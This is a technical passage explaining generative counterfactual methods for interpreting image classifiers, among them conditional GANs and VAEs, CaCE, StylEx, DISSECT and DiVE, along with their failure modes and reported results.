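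Sorting the training images into bins requires only the classifier's scores, but the KL loss requires its gradients. If a service returns only predictions, the user would have to either omit that loss or train a copy of the classifier and explain the copy.

The generator also gives only one image per request. If either a wider mouth or narrower eyes would raise the classifier's score, the generator may only ever show one of these changes. *DISSECT* (2021) proposes a method with several traversals to address this limit.

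### Why features the classifier ignores can change

The most serious weakness is that the discriminator is conditioned on the bin, so it rewards images that are typical of their bin. Typical images contain features that correlate with a high score without causing it.

Suppose a smile classifier's score depends only on the mouth. Half of the training faces score near 1 and half near 0. Lipstick appears on 70% of the high-scoring faces and 30% of the low-scoring ones, or 50% overall. If the generator changed only the mouth's shape, half of the faces it produced for bin 9 would have lipstick, compared with 70% of the real faces in that bin. The discriminator can use this difference to detect generated images.

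An ideal discriminator of this design scores an image by the logarithm of its frequency among real images divided by its frequency among generated ones. In bin 9, lipstick contributes ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and bare lips contribute ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. Adding lipstick therefore improves the generator's score from the discriminator by 0.85, although the classifier's score doesn't change.

The other losses do little to stop this. The KL loss depends only on the score, which is the same with or without lipstick. The reconstruction loss applies only when the user requests no change. The cycle loss penalizes the lipstick only if the generator cannot remove it when converting the image back, and a faint trace of the bare lips would be enough to let the generator do so. A user looking at the finished row would see lipstick appear as the score rises and wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to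 it. The same problem makes Singla and colleagues' experiment with a gender-biased smile classifier harder to interpret, because gender changed along with the smile.

The problem also occurs without score bins. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes it in a 2018 adversarial method trained to make an image indistinguishable from images of another class. The method's changes included irrelevant differences between the two classes.

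DeGrave and colleagues fixed progressive exaggeration by removing the bin number from the discriminator. The new discriminator compares generated images with real images of any score. In the lipstick example, half of the faces in both sets wear lipstick, so lipstick alone no longer distinguishes generated images from real ones. The generator then learns what a high-scoring image should look like only from the classifier's output, through the KL loss.

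They write that this ensures the generator changes only attributes that affect the classifier. That is probably too strong. If 70% of real smiling faces wear lipstick but only 50% of generated smiling faces do, a capable discriminator could detect the difference from the mouth and the lips' colour together. It wouldn't need the bin number, because the smile already shows which bin the face belongs to. The repair removes the term that rewards such features directly, which may help a great deal in practice, but the generator still has an incentive to change them wherever two features are strongly linked in the training images.

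The repair also has a drawback, because an unconditional discriminator accepts a realistic face in bin 9 even if it isn't smiling. If a slight change of texture is enough to raise the score, the generator can make that change and leave the mouth closed, producing an adversarial endpoint. A conditional discriminator discourages this because most real faces in bin 9 are smiling. Its pressure toward typical images therefore adds irrelevant features, but it also helps make the image a convincing member of the new class.

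The cycle loss also affects this balance. At its original weight of 100, it favours edits that are almost invisible. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight step by step to 3, until the differences were large enough to see but the images were still similar to the originals.

They also had dermatologists compare two generated versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant, instead of comparing the photograph with one version. The same generator makes both, so any change it makes to every image, such as smoothing the skin, appears in both and largely cancels out. With the original photograph, that change would appear as a difference. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), which proposes GAN counterfactuals for images of tuberculosis and brain tumours, uses the difference between the original and the counterfactual as the explanation.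 That difference also contains reconstruction error unless the generator leaves the parts it isn't meant to edit unchanged.

When DeGrave and colleagues independently retrained a generator, the same attributes changed. This makes it less likely that the changes were an accident of training, but both generators learned from the same images and would have picked up the same links between features.

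A better test changes the suspected feature without using the generator. The skin counterfactuals often differed in how pink the image was, so DeGrave and colleagues used a fixed formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 images in one collection and ran the classifiers again. When images were pinker, one classifier predicted benign more often and another predicted malignant more often. This matches the counterfactuals and confirms that the classifiers respond to colour. No formula can change most of the other attributes, such as an irregular pigment network, without changing something else, so the evidence for those still depends on the generator.

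### Giving the generator both predictions

*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Van Looveren and colleagues, also trains a conditional GAN on the classifier's output, but its generator receives the photograph itself, along with the current and target predictions. The generator keeps the image at full resolution instead of compressing it into a short code, so fine detail can reach the output more directly. The condition is a set of class probabilities, so one generator can handle several classes.

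The original prediction determines whether the generator has to change the face from young to old or from old to young. It also allows the generator to turn the counterfactual back into the photograph, as the cycle loss requires. In that step, the counterfactual is the input, the classifier's prediction for it is the current prediction, and the prediction for the photograph is the target.

Unlike progressive exaggeration, the method of Van Looveren and colleagues directly penalizes the pixel difference between the photograph and the counterfactual. In the lipstick example, the penalty would increase with every pixel of lipstick the generator added. But it penalizes relevant and irrelevant changes alike.

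The test used CelebA, with four classes that combine young or old with smiling or not smiling. The FID was 5.76, against 96.56 for an earlier conditional GAN, the Born Identity Network. That network tended to add a similar smile to every face regardless of its expression. The score of 5.76 isn't comparable with the 35.8 for progressive exaggeration, because the classes and sets of images differ, and a penalty on pixel changes lowers the FID by leaving more of each photograph unchanged. The paper gives neither a flip rate nor a face-verification rate. The result is therefore strong evidence that the images are realistic, but provides little evidence of how well they explain the classifier.

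Training uses only the classifier's predictions, whereas the Born Identity Network also requires the true labels. The difference matters because the classifier in the test was only 81.8% accurate. A network trained on true labels would sometimes push an image toward what a class really looks like, even where the classifier had learned something else.

The discriminator still receives the target prediction, so it can reward accompanying features, just as in progressive exaggeration. This can also bring counterfactuals closer to real examples of the target class, as an experiment on heartbeat recordings shows. Van Looveren and colleagues compared their GAN with CFProto, a search guided by typical examples of each class. CFProto made smaller changes (0.45 on average, against 0.57 for the GAN), but its results were farther from real recordings of the target class (0.22 and 0.21 for the two classes,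 against 0.096 and 0.15 for the GAN). The researchers observed that CFProto's changes often resembled adversarial perturbations.

Zhao (2020), in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, has the generator produce only the change, which the method then adds to the photograph:

$$x' = x + g(x, y')$$

Where the generator outputs zero, the pixel stays unchanged, so the method avoids the reconstruction error of an encoder. Excluding training time, it produced about 201 explanations per second on one GPU, compared with 63 for a method that optimizes each image separately.

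Two losses push Zhao's images toward the target class. One uses the fixed classifier under study, and the other uses an extra classifier inside the discriminator, trained on the dataset's labels. The extra classifier can reward a feature of the labelled class that the classifier under study does not use, so this design has the same weakness in another form. Zhao reports clear results on digits, letters and Chinese characters, where a change usually means adding or erasing a stroke, but weaker results on photographs of similar bird species.

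## Using a conditional VAE

A conditional VAE makes a counterfactual when the user changes one of its inputs, as a conditional GAN does, but it has no discriminator that rewards images typical of the new condition. Its encoder q(z|x,c) and decoder p(x|z,c) both receive the condition c, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x,c)}\big[\log p(x|z,c)\big] - D_{KL}\big[q(z|x,c)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

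Since the decoder already receives c, the code z only needs to describe the rest of the image. If c indicates that a face is smiling, z can describe the person, the pose and the lighting.

To make a counterfactual, the user encodes the photograph with its present condition c and keeps the resulting code z. The decoder turns z and c into the reconstruction, and the same z with a new condition c′ into the changed image. The classifier then scores both:

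$$\hat{x} = g(z, c), \qquad x' = g(z, c'), \qquad \text{effect} = f(x') - f(\hat{x})$$

This takes one pass through the encoder and two through the decoder, without a search or the classifier's gradient. The objective doesn't include f, so nothing guarantees that the prediction will flip.

### What the condition represents

The condition can be a human label for the class itself. Changing the label from "not smiling" to "smiling" shows what people call a smile, and the classifier's score shows whether the classifier detects it. The image alone reveals nothing about the classifier, because the VAE never received the classifier's output.

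The condition can also be a concept other than the class, such as glasses. Changing it shows how much the prediction depends on glasses, and a small effect is as informative as a change in the predicted class. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) describes this procedure for labelled attributes, first using a causal model to determine which other attributes should also change. For example, if the causal model includes an effect of age on hair colour, making a face older also turns the hair grey.

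If the VAE is conditioned on the classifier's output, changing that condition shows how images that the classifier calls "smiling" differ from the others. As with conditional GANs, the differences can include features that are only correlated with a high score, such as lipstick. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* uses a GAN for images, but its framework also allows autoencoders.

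### When the decoder ignores the condition

Suppose the code z of a smiling face still records the raised cheeks and open mouth. The decoder can then draw the smile from z alone and need not learn to use c. When the user changes c to "not smiling", the face still smiles and the classifier's score stays the same. A user who looks only at the score would conclude that smiles don't affect the classifier.

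Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues point out in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) that nothing in the objective forces z to exclude the label. The KL term penalizes storing the label again in z, but only slightly. A balanced yes-or-no label contains ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information, so storing it in z can add as little as 0.69 to the KL term. For a 128-by-128 colour image and a decoder standard deviation of 0.1, lowering the average squared error per pixel value by about 0.0000003 offsets this increase.

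Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Information Factorization*, measured the problem on CelebA with conditional VAEs that also used a discriminator to sharpen the images. They requested faces without a smile and used a separate classifier to count how many they got. An earlier model succeeded in 22% of cases, while their own, which penalizes label information in z, succeeded in 98%. Both had the same reconstruction error, so this failure can't be detected by checking how good the reconstructions are. When they removed only the penalty from their model, success fell to 28%.

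Testing the decoder on random codes can also miss the problem. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) reports that a model can ignore a changed condition for an encoded image even if it follows the condition when generating images from random codes. This is likely because a random code doesn't contain a particular person's smile that could conflict with c.

A more direct test is to train a small network to predict c from z and measure its accuracy on codes it has not seen. If half of the faces smile, guessing is right 50% of the time, and 95% accuracy would show that z still contains the smile. An accuracy between these is harder to interpret. If 70% of smiling faces and 30% of the others wear lipstick, the network can reach 70% accuracy from a code that records lipstick but nothing about the mouth's shape. Lipstick should stay in z, so this result doesn't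 indicate a fault.

The user should therefore test the images as well, by decoding each code with both conditions and using a separate classifier to detect smiles. If the decoder ignores c, the two sets of images are identical. The share of "smiling" images classified as smiling and the share of "not smiling" images classified as not smiling would then add up to about 100%, compared with 200% for a decoder that follows c perfectly. In a smaller model without the penalty, Creswell and colleagues found 81.3% and 18.8%, which add up to 100.1%. The classifier under study should not be used for this test, because a low score could mean either that the VAE didn't produce a smile or that the classifier doesn't respond to smiles.

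### When the condition replaces the image

The opposite failure is that z contains too little. If it contains nothing useful, the decoder outputs E[x | c], the average of all training images with that condition, which is an extreme case of the averaging that blurs VAE images. A large weight on the KL term encourages this because it increases the penalty for storing details in z. A very detailed condition, such as a list of forty attributes, also encourages it because the condition already describes much of the face.

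Changing c then replaces the photograph with a blurred, generic smiling face. The prediction may flip with high confidence, but the user can't tell how much of the change in prediction came from the smile and how much from losing the original person.

To detect this, the user can encode many different faces and compare how much they vary after the condition changes with how much their reconstructions vary:

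$$R = \frac{\text{average of } d(x'_i, x'_j)}{\text{average of } d(\hat{x}_i, \hat{x}_j)}$$

Both averages cover all pairs of different faces, and all the faces should start with the same condition. If the average distance is 0.50 between reconstructions and 0.45 between changed images, R is 0.9 and the faces are still distinct. If the second distance is 0.05, R is 0.1 and the changed faces are nearly identical. The reconstructions should also be compared with the photographs, because R is misleading if the reconstructions are already close to an average face.

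### Added penalties

The penalty used by Creswell and colleagues turns the prediction test into a training loss. An auxiliary network A learns to predict c from z, while the encoder E learns to make it fail:

$$\min_{A} \max_{E} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cross-entropy}\big(A(E(x)),\, c\big)\big]$$

*Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses a similar penalty on the information that z and the label share. Neither penalty directly ensures that z keeps the rest of the image, so Slavutsky and colleagues add a second decoder that has to reconstruct the image from z alone. In their test with glasses as the condition, this decoder drew faint "pseudo-glasses" on every face, whether or not the person wore any. This is what should happen if z has no information about glasses, since the decoder's best guess is then a mixture of both cases. Slavutsky and colleagues didn't use the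 model to explain a classifier.

Removing all label information from z can cause another problem. In the lipstick example, the auxiliary network can predict the smile from lipstick, so the encoder has to remove lipstick from z as well. With the penalty, the decoder no longer ignores c, but it also has to infer lipstick from c, so changing c to "smiling" adds some lipstick to the face. A training set in which lipstick is equally common among smiling and unsmiling faces avoids this.

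Another remedy is to test the changed images during training. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* trains a network to predict the new condition from the counterfactual, and rewards the generator when the prediction is correct. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) uses this step to fine-tune on datasets where the model ignored the condition. Creswell and colleagues had applied a similar loss to reconstructions and found no clear benefit. A decoder that ignores c can still satisfy the loss on reconstructions, because there the label and the code agree.

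Following the condition more strictly can also make reconstruction worse. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) reports this trade-off for a deep conditional VAE on high-resolution CelebA faces. In the experiments by Creswell and colleagues, raising the KL weight from 0.005 to 0.1 increased the success rate from 98% to 100%, but also increased the reconstruction error from 0.011 to 0.020.

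### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used conditional VAEs to measure how much a concept affects a classifier. Their example is a dataset in which cars and bicycles often appear together. Photographs with cars then get higher "bicycle" scores on average, even if removing the cars would leave the scores unchanged. To separate the two cases, they define the effect of a concept C as

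$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,|\,do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,|\,do(C=0)\big]$$

The notation do(C = 1) means adding the concept to every image while leaving everything else unchanged. An average over images that already contain the concept would also include the effects of whatever tends to appear with it.

The decoder-only estimator draws random codes, decodes each with and without the concept, and averages the difference in the classifier's score. The encoder-decoder estimator starts from real images. It encodes each one with its current concept label, decodes it with the opposite label, and compares the scores of the real and generated images, so it also gives a result for each image. In one CelebA example, the classifier was trained on data where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave an image of a woman with glasses a score of 0.88 for "woman" and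 the generated version without glasses a score of 0.40, an effect of 0.48.

Both estimators rely on the VAE changing only the concept. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since a VAE trained on street scenes could add cars when conditioned on bicycles. The definition also fails for mutually exclusive concepts, such as black and blond hair, because adding one means removing the other.

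The estimators were tested on images that could be edited exactly, so the true effect was known. One dataset has horizontal and vertical bars in red or green, with colour as the concept. Another has photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in at a fixed size and place. The percentages in the table are the share of each class's training images that had the concept. The last column is the plain difference in average score between images with and without the concept.

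| Dataset | Share in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

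The plain difference was always too large. The decoder-only estimate stayed within about 0.06 of the true effect, while the encoder-decoder estimate was often half the true effect or less. In the third row, a user relying on the encoder-decoder estimate would conclude that the classifier hardly responds to colour. On coloured digits, both estimators came within 0.005 of the true effect.

Goyal and colleagues note that the decoder-only version did better but don't explain why. Label leakage is one plausible reason. The code of a real red bar may still contain information about its colour, so the decoder changes the colour only partly, whereas a random code has no original colour to preserve. Trying to predict the bars' colours from their codes would test this.

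The encoder-decoder estimate also includes reconstruction error, because it uses the real image's score. If the VAE raises every score by s, the estimate is too low by s for images with the concept and too high by s for images without it. These errors cancel only if the two groups are the same size. Using the reconstruction's score instead of the real image's avoids this error.

For hair colour on CelebA the true effect is unknown, so they compared their results with counterfactuals from StarGAN, an image-editing GAN. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data had blond hair, the estimated effect was 0.52 with StarGAN, 0.51 with the encoder-decoder estimator and 0.59 with the decoder-only estimator. The StarGAN figure comes from the same formula applied to the same photographs, so its close match with the encoder-decoder estimate doesn't show that the encoder-decoder version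 is more accurate here. The generator's quality also affected the estimates. On coloured digits, a VAE with a convolutional encoder gave estimates 8% to 49% closer to the truth than one with a simpler encoder.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown. The first uses the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect. On coloured digits, its effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2. The second adds a random mark unrelated to the class, and its effect was 0.003, close to the expected zero. Failing either check suggests that the method's estimates are unreliable, but passing both doesn't prove that they are accurate. The random mark doesn't tend to appear with any other feature, so the second check can't detect a VAE that also adds cars when it should add only bicycles.

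### LAPACE: paths to class centres

LAPACE, which Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, introduced, uses the classifier's predicted class as the condition but doesn't give it to the decoder. Instead, each class has its own clusters in latent space. The encoder receives the image and its class c, then estimates a cluster k and a code z. Training maximizes

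$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x|z) + \log\frac{p(z|k)}{q(z|x,k,c)} + \log\frac{p(k|c)}{q(k|x,c)}\right]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second keeps codes near their cluster's centre, and the third encourages the model to use all the clusters of a class. The decoder depends on z for information about the class, so label information in z is intended here. Changing the class means moving the code in a straight line to the centre μ_k of a cluster in the target class:

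$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z + \tau\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

At τ = 0 the decoder returns the reconstruction, and at τ = 1 it returns a typical example of the target class. The user runs the classifier on images along the path and can stop at the first one it assigns to the target class. This search needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients. Each cluster gives a separate path.

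All paths to a cluster end at the same example, whatever the input. Jiang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because small changes to the input can't change the endpoint. But the endpoint contains nothing specific to the input, which is a drawback when explaining a single image. The first image on the path that flips the prediction is more useful for that purpose.

The evaluation of LAPACE used only tabular data on credit, wine, census incomes and reoffending. The classifiers assigned every decoded cluster centre to its intended class. LAPACE produced the most plausible results of the methods compared, although results from nearest-neighbour methods stayed closer to the original records.

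The only images in the LAPACE paper show a handwritten 5 gradually becoming a 7. One of the sevens had a dash through it, and penalizing bright pixels in that area removed it. The VAE was trained on the true digit labels, not on a classifier's predictions, and the paper reports no flip rate for it. The example therefore shows that the paths can produce readable digits, but provides no evidence that LAPACE can explain an image classifier.

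## Separating the attributes that change the prediction

Suppose a traversal takes a face from "not smiling" to "smiling", and the mouth opens, the skin becomes smoother and the background gets lighter. The images don't show which of these changes raised the classifier's score, which may depend on the mouth alone or on all three changes together.

Three methods from 2021 are designed to show separately each attribute that changes the prediction. StylEx tests a generator's coordinates one at a time. DISSECT trains one generator to make several different traversals. DiVE searches for several counterfactuals at once and penalizes similarity between them.

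### How StylEx trains its generator

For StylEx, Lang and colleagues train a StyleGAN2 generator, a discriminator and an encoder together while keeping the classifier fixed. The encoder turns a photograph x into a vector E(x). StylEx appends the classifier's output f(x) to this vector, and small linear maps convert the combined vector into StyleGAN2's style coordinates. The generator then produces the reconstruction x̂ = g(E(x), f(x)) from these coordinates. Because f(x) feeds directly into the style coordinates, some of them can come to control features that affect the classifier's output.

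Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{adv} + L_{reg} + L_{rec} + L_{cls}$$

The first is the usual adversarial loss, and the second is StyleGAN2's own regularizer. The other two are

$$L_{rec} = \lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(\hat{x}, x) + \lVert E(\hat{x}) - E(x)\rVert_1, \qquad L_{cls} = D_{KL}\big(f(\hat{x})\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

If the classifier gives a retinal photograph a score of 0.9 for disease but gives its reconstruction only 0.5, L_cls is 0.51. The loss falls to zero when the scores agree, so minimizing it encourages the generator to reproduce the signs of disease that the classifier uses.

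None of these losses requires each coordinate to control a single attribute. StylEx relies instead on single coordinates in StyleGAN2 tending to have local effects. In *Introducing StylEx*, Lang and Mosseri (2022) write that changing one attribute does not affect others, but the training can at best make this likely.

### How AttFind ranks the coordinates

After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the coordinates that move the classifier toward a class y. It starts with images that the classifier assigns to another class. For every image x, it moves each coordinate s up and down (d = 1 or −1), generates the new image and records the change in the logit a for class y:

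$$\Delta[x, s, d] = a_y(\tilde{x}_{s,d}) - a_y(x)$$

AttFind averages these changes over all the images and selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average. It then removes every image whose logit rose by more than a threshold t, and repeats the selection with the rest. Later rounds can then find coordinates that affect the faces or leaves that the first one barely affects. An image can be removed without changing class, because the rule requires only a large rise in the logit.

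AttFind stops searching when it has found the chosen number of coordinates or has no images left. The printed pseudocode should join the two loop conditions with "and", but it uses "or", which would keep the search running until both stopping conditions were met.

AttFind discards a coordinate if the average logit rises whichever way the coordinate is moved. This removes coordinates with inconsistent effects, but it can also remove a relevant one. If a classifier labels both unusually pale and unusually dark leaves as sick, AttFind would discard the coordinate for brightness. Reconstruction error can cause the same mistake. Suppose moving a coordinate changes the logit by +0.5 in one direction and −0.2 in the other, but reconstructing the photograph already adds 0.3. Measured from the original photograph, the changes are +0.8 and +0.1, so AttFind discards the coordinate. Measuring from the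 reconstruction avoids this.

The search needs no gradients, but it generates two images per coordinate. A 1024-pixel StyleGAN2 has 9,088 coordinates, so each photograph requires 18,176 images. Zaher and colleagues describe the technique as exhaustive and object that it ignores the geometry of the data manifold.

A user can choose between two strategies to explain the prediction for a single photograph. Independent selection ranks the coordinates by how much each one alone changes the prediction. Subset selection changes one coordinate at a time, always the one that helps most given those already changed, and stops when the prediction flips.

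### How well StylEx works

Lang and colleagues tested classifiers of cats and dogs, species of wild cat, perceived gender, perceived age, healthy and sick leaves, 200 bird species, and diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina. Each classifier was at least 95% accurate. For six of the classifiers, the researchers counted how many predictions on 1,000 random images they could flip by changing at most ten coordinates.

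The table compares three ways of choosing the coordinates. The first, by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, picks the StyleSpace coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 whose values differ most between the classes. The second runs AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier, and the third is the full StylEx method.

| Classifier | Coordinates that differ between classes | AttFind without classifier training | StylEx |
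|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Age of a face | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Gender of a face | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cats | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first column shows that a coordinate can differ between classes without much affecting the classifier. Testing each coordinate on the classifier works far better, especially for faces. Training the generator with the classifier adds less than one percentage point for faces, but makes a large difference for leaves, wild cats and retinas, where the classes differ in finer details. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates flipped only a quarter of the predictions, while changing forty flipped 94%.

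Lang and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether people can see the changes, which a high flip rate does not show. Participants watched two animations of one attribute, then one more of that attribute and one of a different attribute, and picked which of the last two matched the first two. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants were right 92% to 98% of the time for StylEx and 65% to 91% for the method of Wu and colleagues.

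Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier, and for all but one of StylEx's coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word. This is good evidence that the attributes are recognizable but weaker evidence that they are separate, because participants were asked for only one change and had no reason to report any others they noticed. The study also left out the retinal images, where the flip rate was highest and a layperson would find the changes hardest to judge.

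### Changes that work only together

AttFind can miss coordinates that have little effect alone but a large effect in combination. In an invented example, a smile classifier gives a face a logit of −2.0 (a probability of 0.12). The prediction flips when the logit rises above zero.

| Coordinates changed | Change in logit | New probability | Prediction flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised mouth corners | +0.9 | 0.25 | No |
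| Raised cheeks | +0.6 | 0.20 | No |
| Parted lips | +0.2 | 0.14 | No |
| White teeth | +0.1 | 0.13 | No |
| Lighter background | 0.0 | 0.12 | No |
| Mouth corners and cheeks | +1.5 | 0.38 | No |
| Parted lips and white teeth | +2.5 | 0.62 | Yes |

Parting the lips alone shows only a dark gap, and whitening the teeth does almost nothing while the mouth is closed. Making both changes reveals a row of teeth and flips the prediction. A user who tested each coordinate alone and kept the two with the largest effects would choose the mouth corners and cheeks, which together do not flip the prediction, and would conclude that teeth hardly matter.

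Subset selection helps only partly. If all the other effects add up, it chooses the mouth corners, then the cheeks, then the parted lips, and reaches a logit of −0.3. Adding the teeth raises the logit to +2.0. The resulting counterfactual contains two changes that were not needed to flip the prediction, and the search would have failed if it had been limited to three coordinates.

Undoing the selected changes one at a time corrects this. After the change to the mouth corners is undone, the logit is still +1.1, and after the change to the cheeks is undone as well, it is +0.5. Undoing either of the remaining two changes brings back the original prediction, so both must stay. This takes only a few more images, but it works only if the first search found a set that flips the prediction. Testing every pair would certainly find this one, but 9,088 coordinates form about 41 million pairs, each with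 four combinations of directions.

In an example from Lang and colleagues, changing any one of three coordinates had a small effect on the classifier's output for a sick leaf, but changing all three together changed the prediction to healthy. The coordinates may interact, or their small effects may just add up to enough to flip the prediction. A user can tell which by comparing the joint change in the logit with the sum of the separate changes. In the invented example, the joint change for lips and teeth is 2.5 and the sum is 0.3.

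### DISSECT: several traversals from one generator

*DISSECT*, by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, extends progressive exaggeration by giving the generator a traversal number k as well as the requested score. With two traversals, a user can request a score of 0.9 from each and compare the two images. The original losses do not make these images differ, so DISSECT adds a network R, the disentangler, which takes an image before and after an edit and predicts which traversal made the change.

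If x̄_k is the edited image and x̃_k the result of changing it back to the original score, the added loss is

$$L_R = \text{CE}\big(k,\, R(x, \bar{x}_k)\big) + \text{CE}\big(k,\, R(\bar{x}_k, \tilde{x}_k)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy. With two traversals that look the same, R can only guess, and the loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. If R gives the correct traversal a probability of 0.95 each time, the loss falls to 0.10. The generator and R both minimize this loss, so the generator learns to make edits that R can tell apart.

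The main baseline was a modified version of progressive exaggeration that also received a traversal number but had no disentangler. To compare the two methods, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a new network to identify which traversal produced each edit. The network could also choose "none", so its success rate could be lower than with random guessing among the traversals. They also measured how often the classifier assigned the edited image to the intended class.

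| Dataset | Traversal identified, baseline | Traversal identified, DISSECT | Intended class, baseline | Intended class, DISSECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured 3D shapes | 30.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Synthetic skin lesions | 0.7% | 74.6% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| CelebA faces | 15.2% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

DISSECT made its traversals much easier to tell apart while reaching the intended class almost as well. On the skin lesions, its traversals included uneven colour, jagged borders and surgical markings, which the researchers had made more common in melanoma images. On CelebA, they trained a smile classifier on data where every smiling face had blond hair or a fringe and no unsmiling face had either. One of DISSECT's traversals mainly made the hair blond, and the other added a fringe. The two baseline traversals showed the same change as each other.

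The classifier for the first dataset accepts an image if the object is red or the floor is cyan. When both are true, changing either colour alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so testing one attribute at a time may make both look irrelevant. DISSECT changed both at once, but its two traversals differed only in the new colours. One produced an orange object on a lime floor, and the other a violet object on a magenta floor. The network could easily distinguish the traversals, although both changed the same two attributes.

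The weight of the disentangler's loss also matters. On CelebA, raising it from 2 to 10 left the traversals about as easy to identify, at 97.2%, but the correlation between requested and obtained scores fell from 0.84 to 0.04, so the edits no longer controlled the classifier's score. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not test whether people could recognize the attributes, and a network can distinguish traversals by details that a person would not notice.

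### DiVE: several counterfactuals from one search

In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) look for changes that a developer would not expect. They call adding a smile a trivial explanation of a smile classifier. They look instead for changes, such as a different hair colour, that flip the prediction while the mouth stays the same.

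Their method, DiVE, first trains a β-TCVAE, a VAE that penalizes statistical dependence between the numbers in its code. The penalty is proportional to the total correlation,

$$TC = D_{KL}\Big[q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big]$$

which is zero when the numbers are independent across the dataset. The aim is for each of the 128 numbers to represent a different feature. The VAE also compares images by the features of a pretrained network instead of by pixels. This reduced the FID of smile counterfactuals from 55.9 to 29.4, against 35.8 for progressive exaggeration.

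DiVE then searches for n changes to the code, ε₁ to ε_n, and decodes each one as x̃ᵢ = g(z + εᵢ). It minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i), y'\big) + \lambda\big(\lVert x - \tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 + \gamma\lVert \epsilon_i\rVert_1\big)\Big] + \alpha\sqrt{\sum_{i \ne j}\cos^2(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)}$$

The term with γ favours changing few of the numbers. The last term is the diversity loss, which is zero when all the changes are at right angles to one another. Squaring the cosine also penalizes opposite directions, so the search can't lower the loss by moving both ways along one line. The paper's formula for the cross-entropy ℓ lacks a minus sign, which an implementation needs.

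Two changes at right angles can still affect the same attribute. One number in the code may widen a smile and another may show the teeth. To find less obvious attributes, DiVE therefore measures how strongly each number affects the classifier and restricts which ones each search may change. The measure is the Fisher information, which for two classes with logit a works out to

$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(1-f)\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

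A number has high Fisher information if small changes in it move the logit, especially for images near the decision boundary. One version of DiVE sorts the numbers by this value and divides them into groups. In the main text, each search may change only the numbers in its own group, but a formula in the appendix freezes that group and leaves all the others free. With four groups, each search can change 32 numbers under the main text's rule and 96 under the appendix's. A second, spectral version groups numbers that affect the prediction jointly, so it is less likely to split a combination such as the lips and teeth.

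The masks are based on the assumption that the most influential numbers represent the attribute the classifier should use. If a smile classifier relies mainly on lipstick, the numbers for lipstick will have the highest Fisher information, and freezing them would hide the bias the developer wants to find. Looking at the counterfactuals from every group is therefore safer.

The table gives results for a classifier that labels faces as young or old. A separate face network counted the attributes that changed. A counterfactual is "non-trivial" if it flips the classifier's prediction while the face network still gives the correct class.

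| Method | Attributes changed | Non-trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.1% |
| xGEM with DiVE's network design | 6.92 | 18.6% |
| xGEM with the β-TCVAE | 6.70 | 34.6% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| DiVE, sorted groups | 4.82 | 43.0% |
| DiVE, spectral groups | 4.58 | 51.1% |

Most of the gain over xGEM came before any masking. Sorting the numbers into groups did not improve the result here, while spectral grouping added 7.6 percentage points. But the measure cannot distinguish a hidden bias from an adversarial endpoint, because in both cases the classifier changes its prediction and the face network does not.

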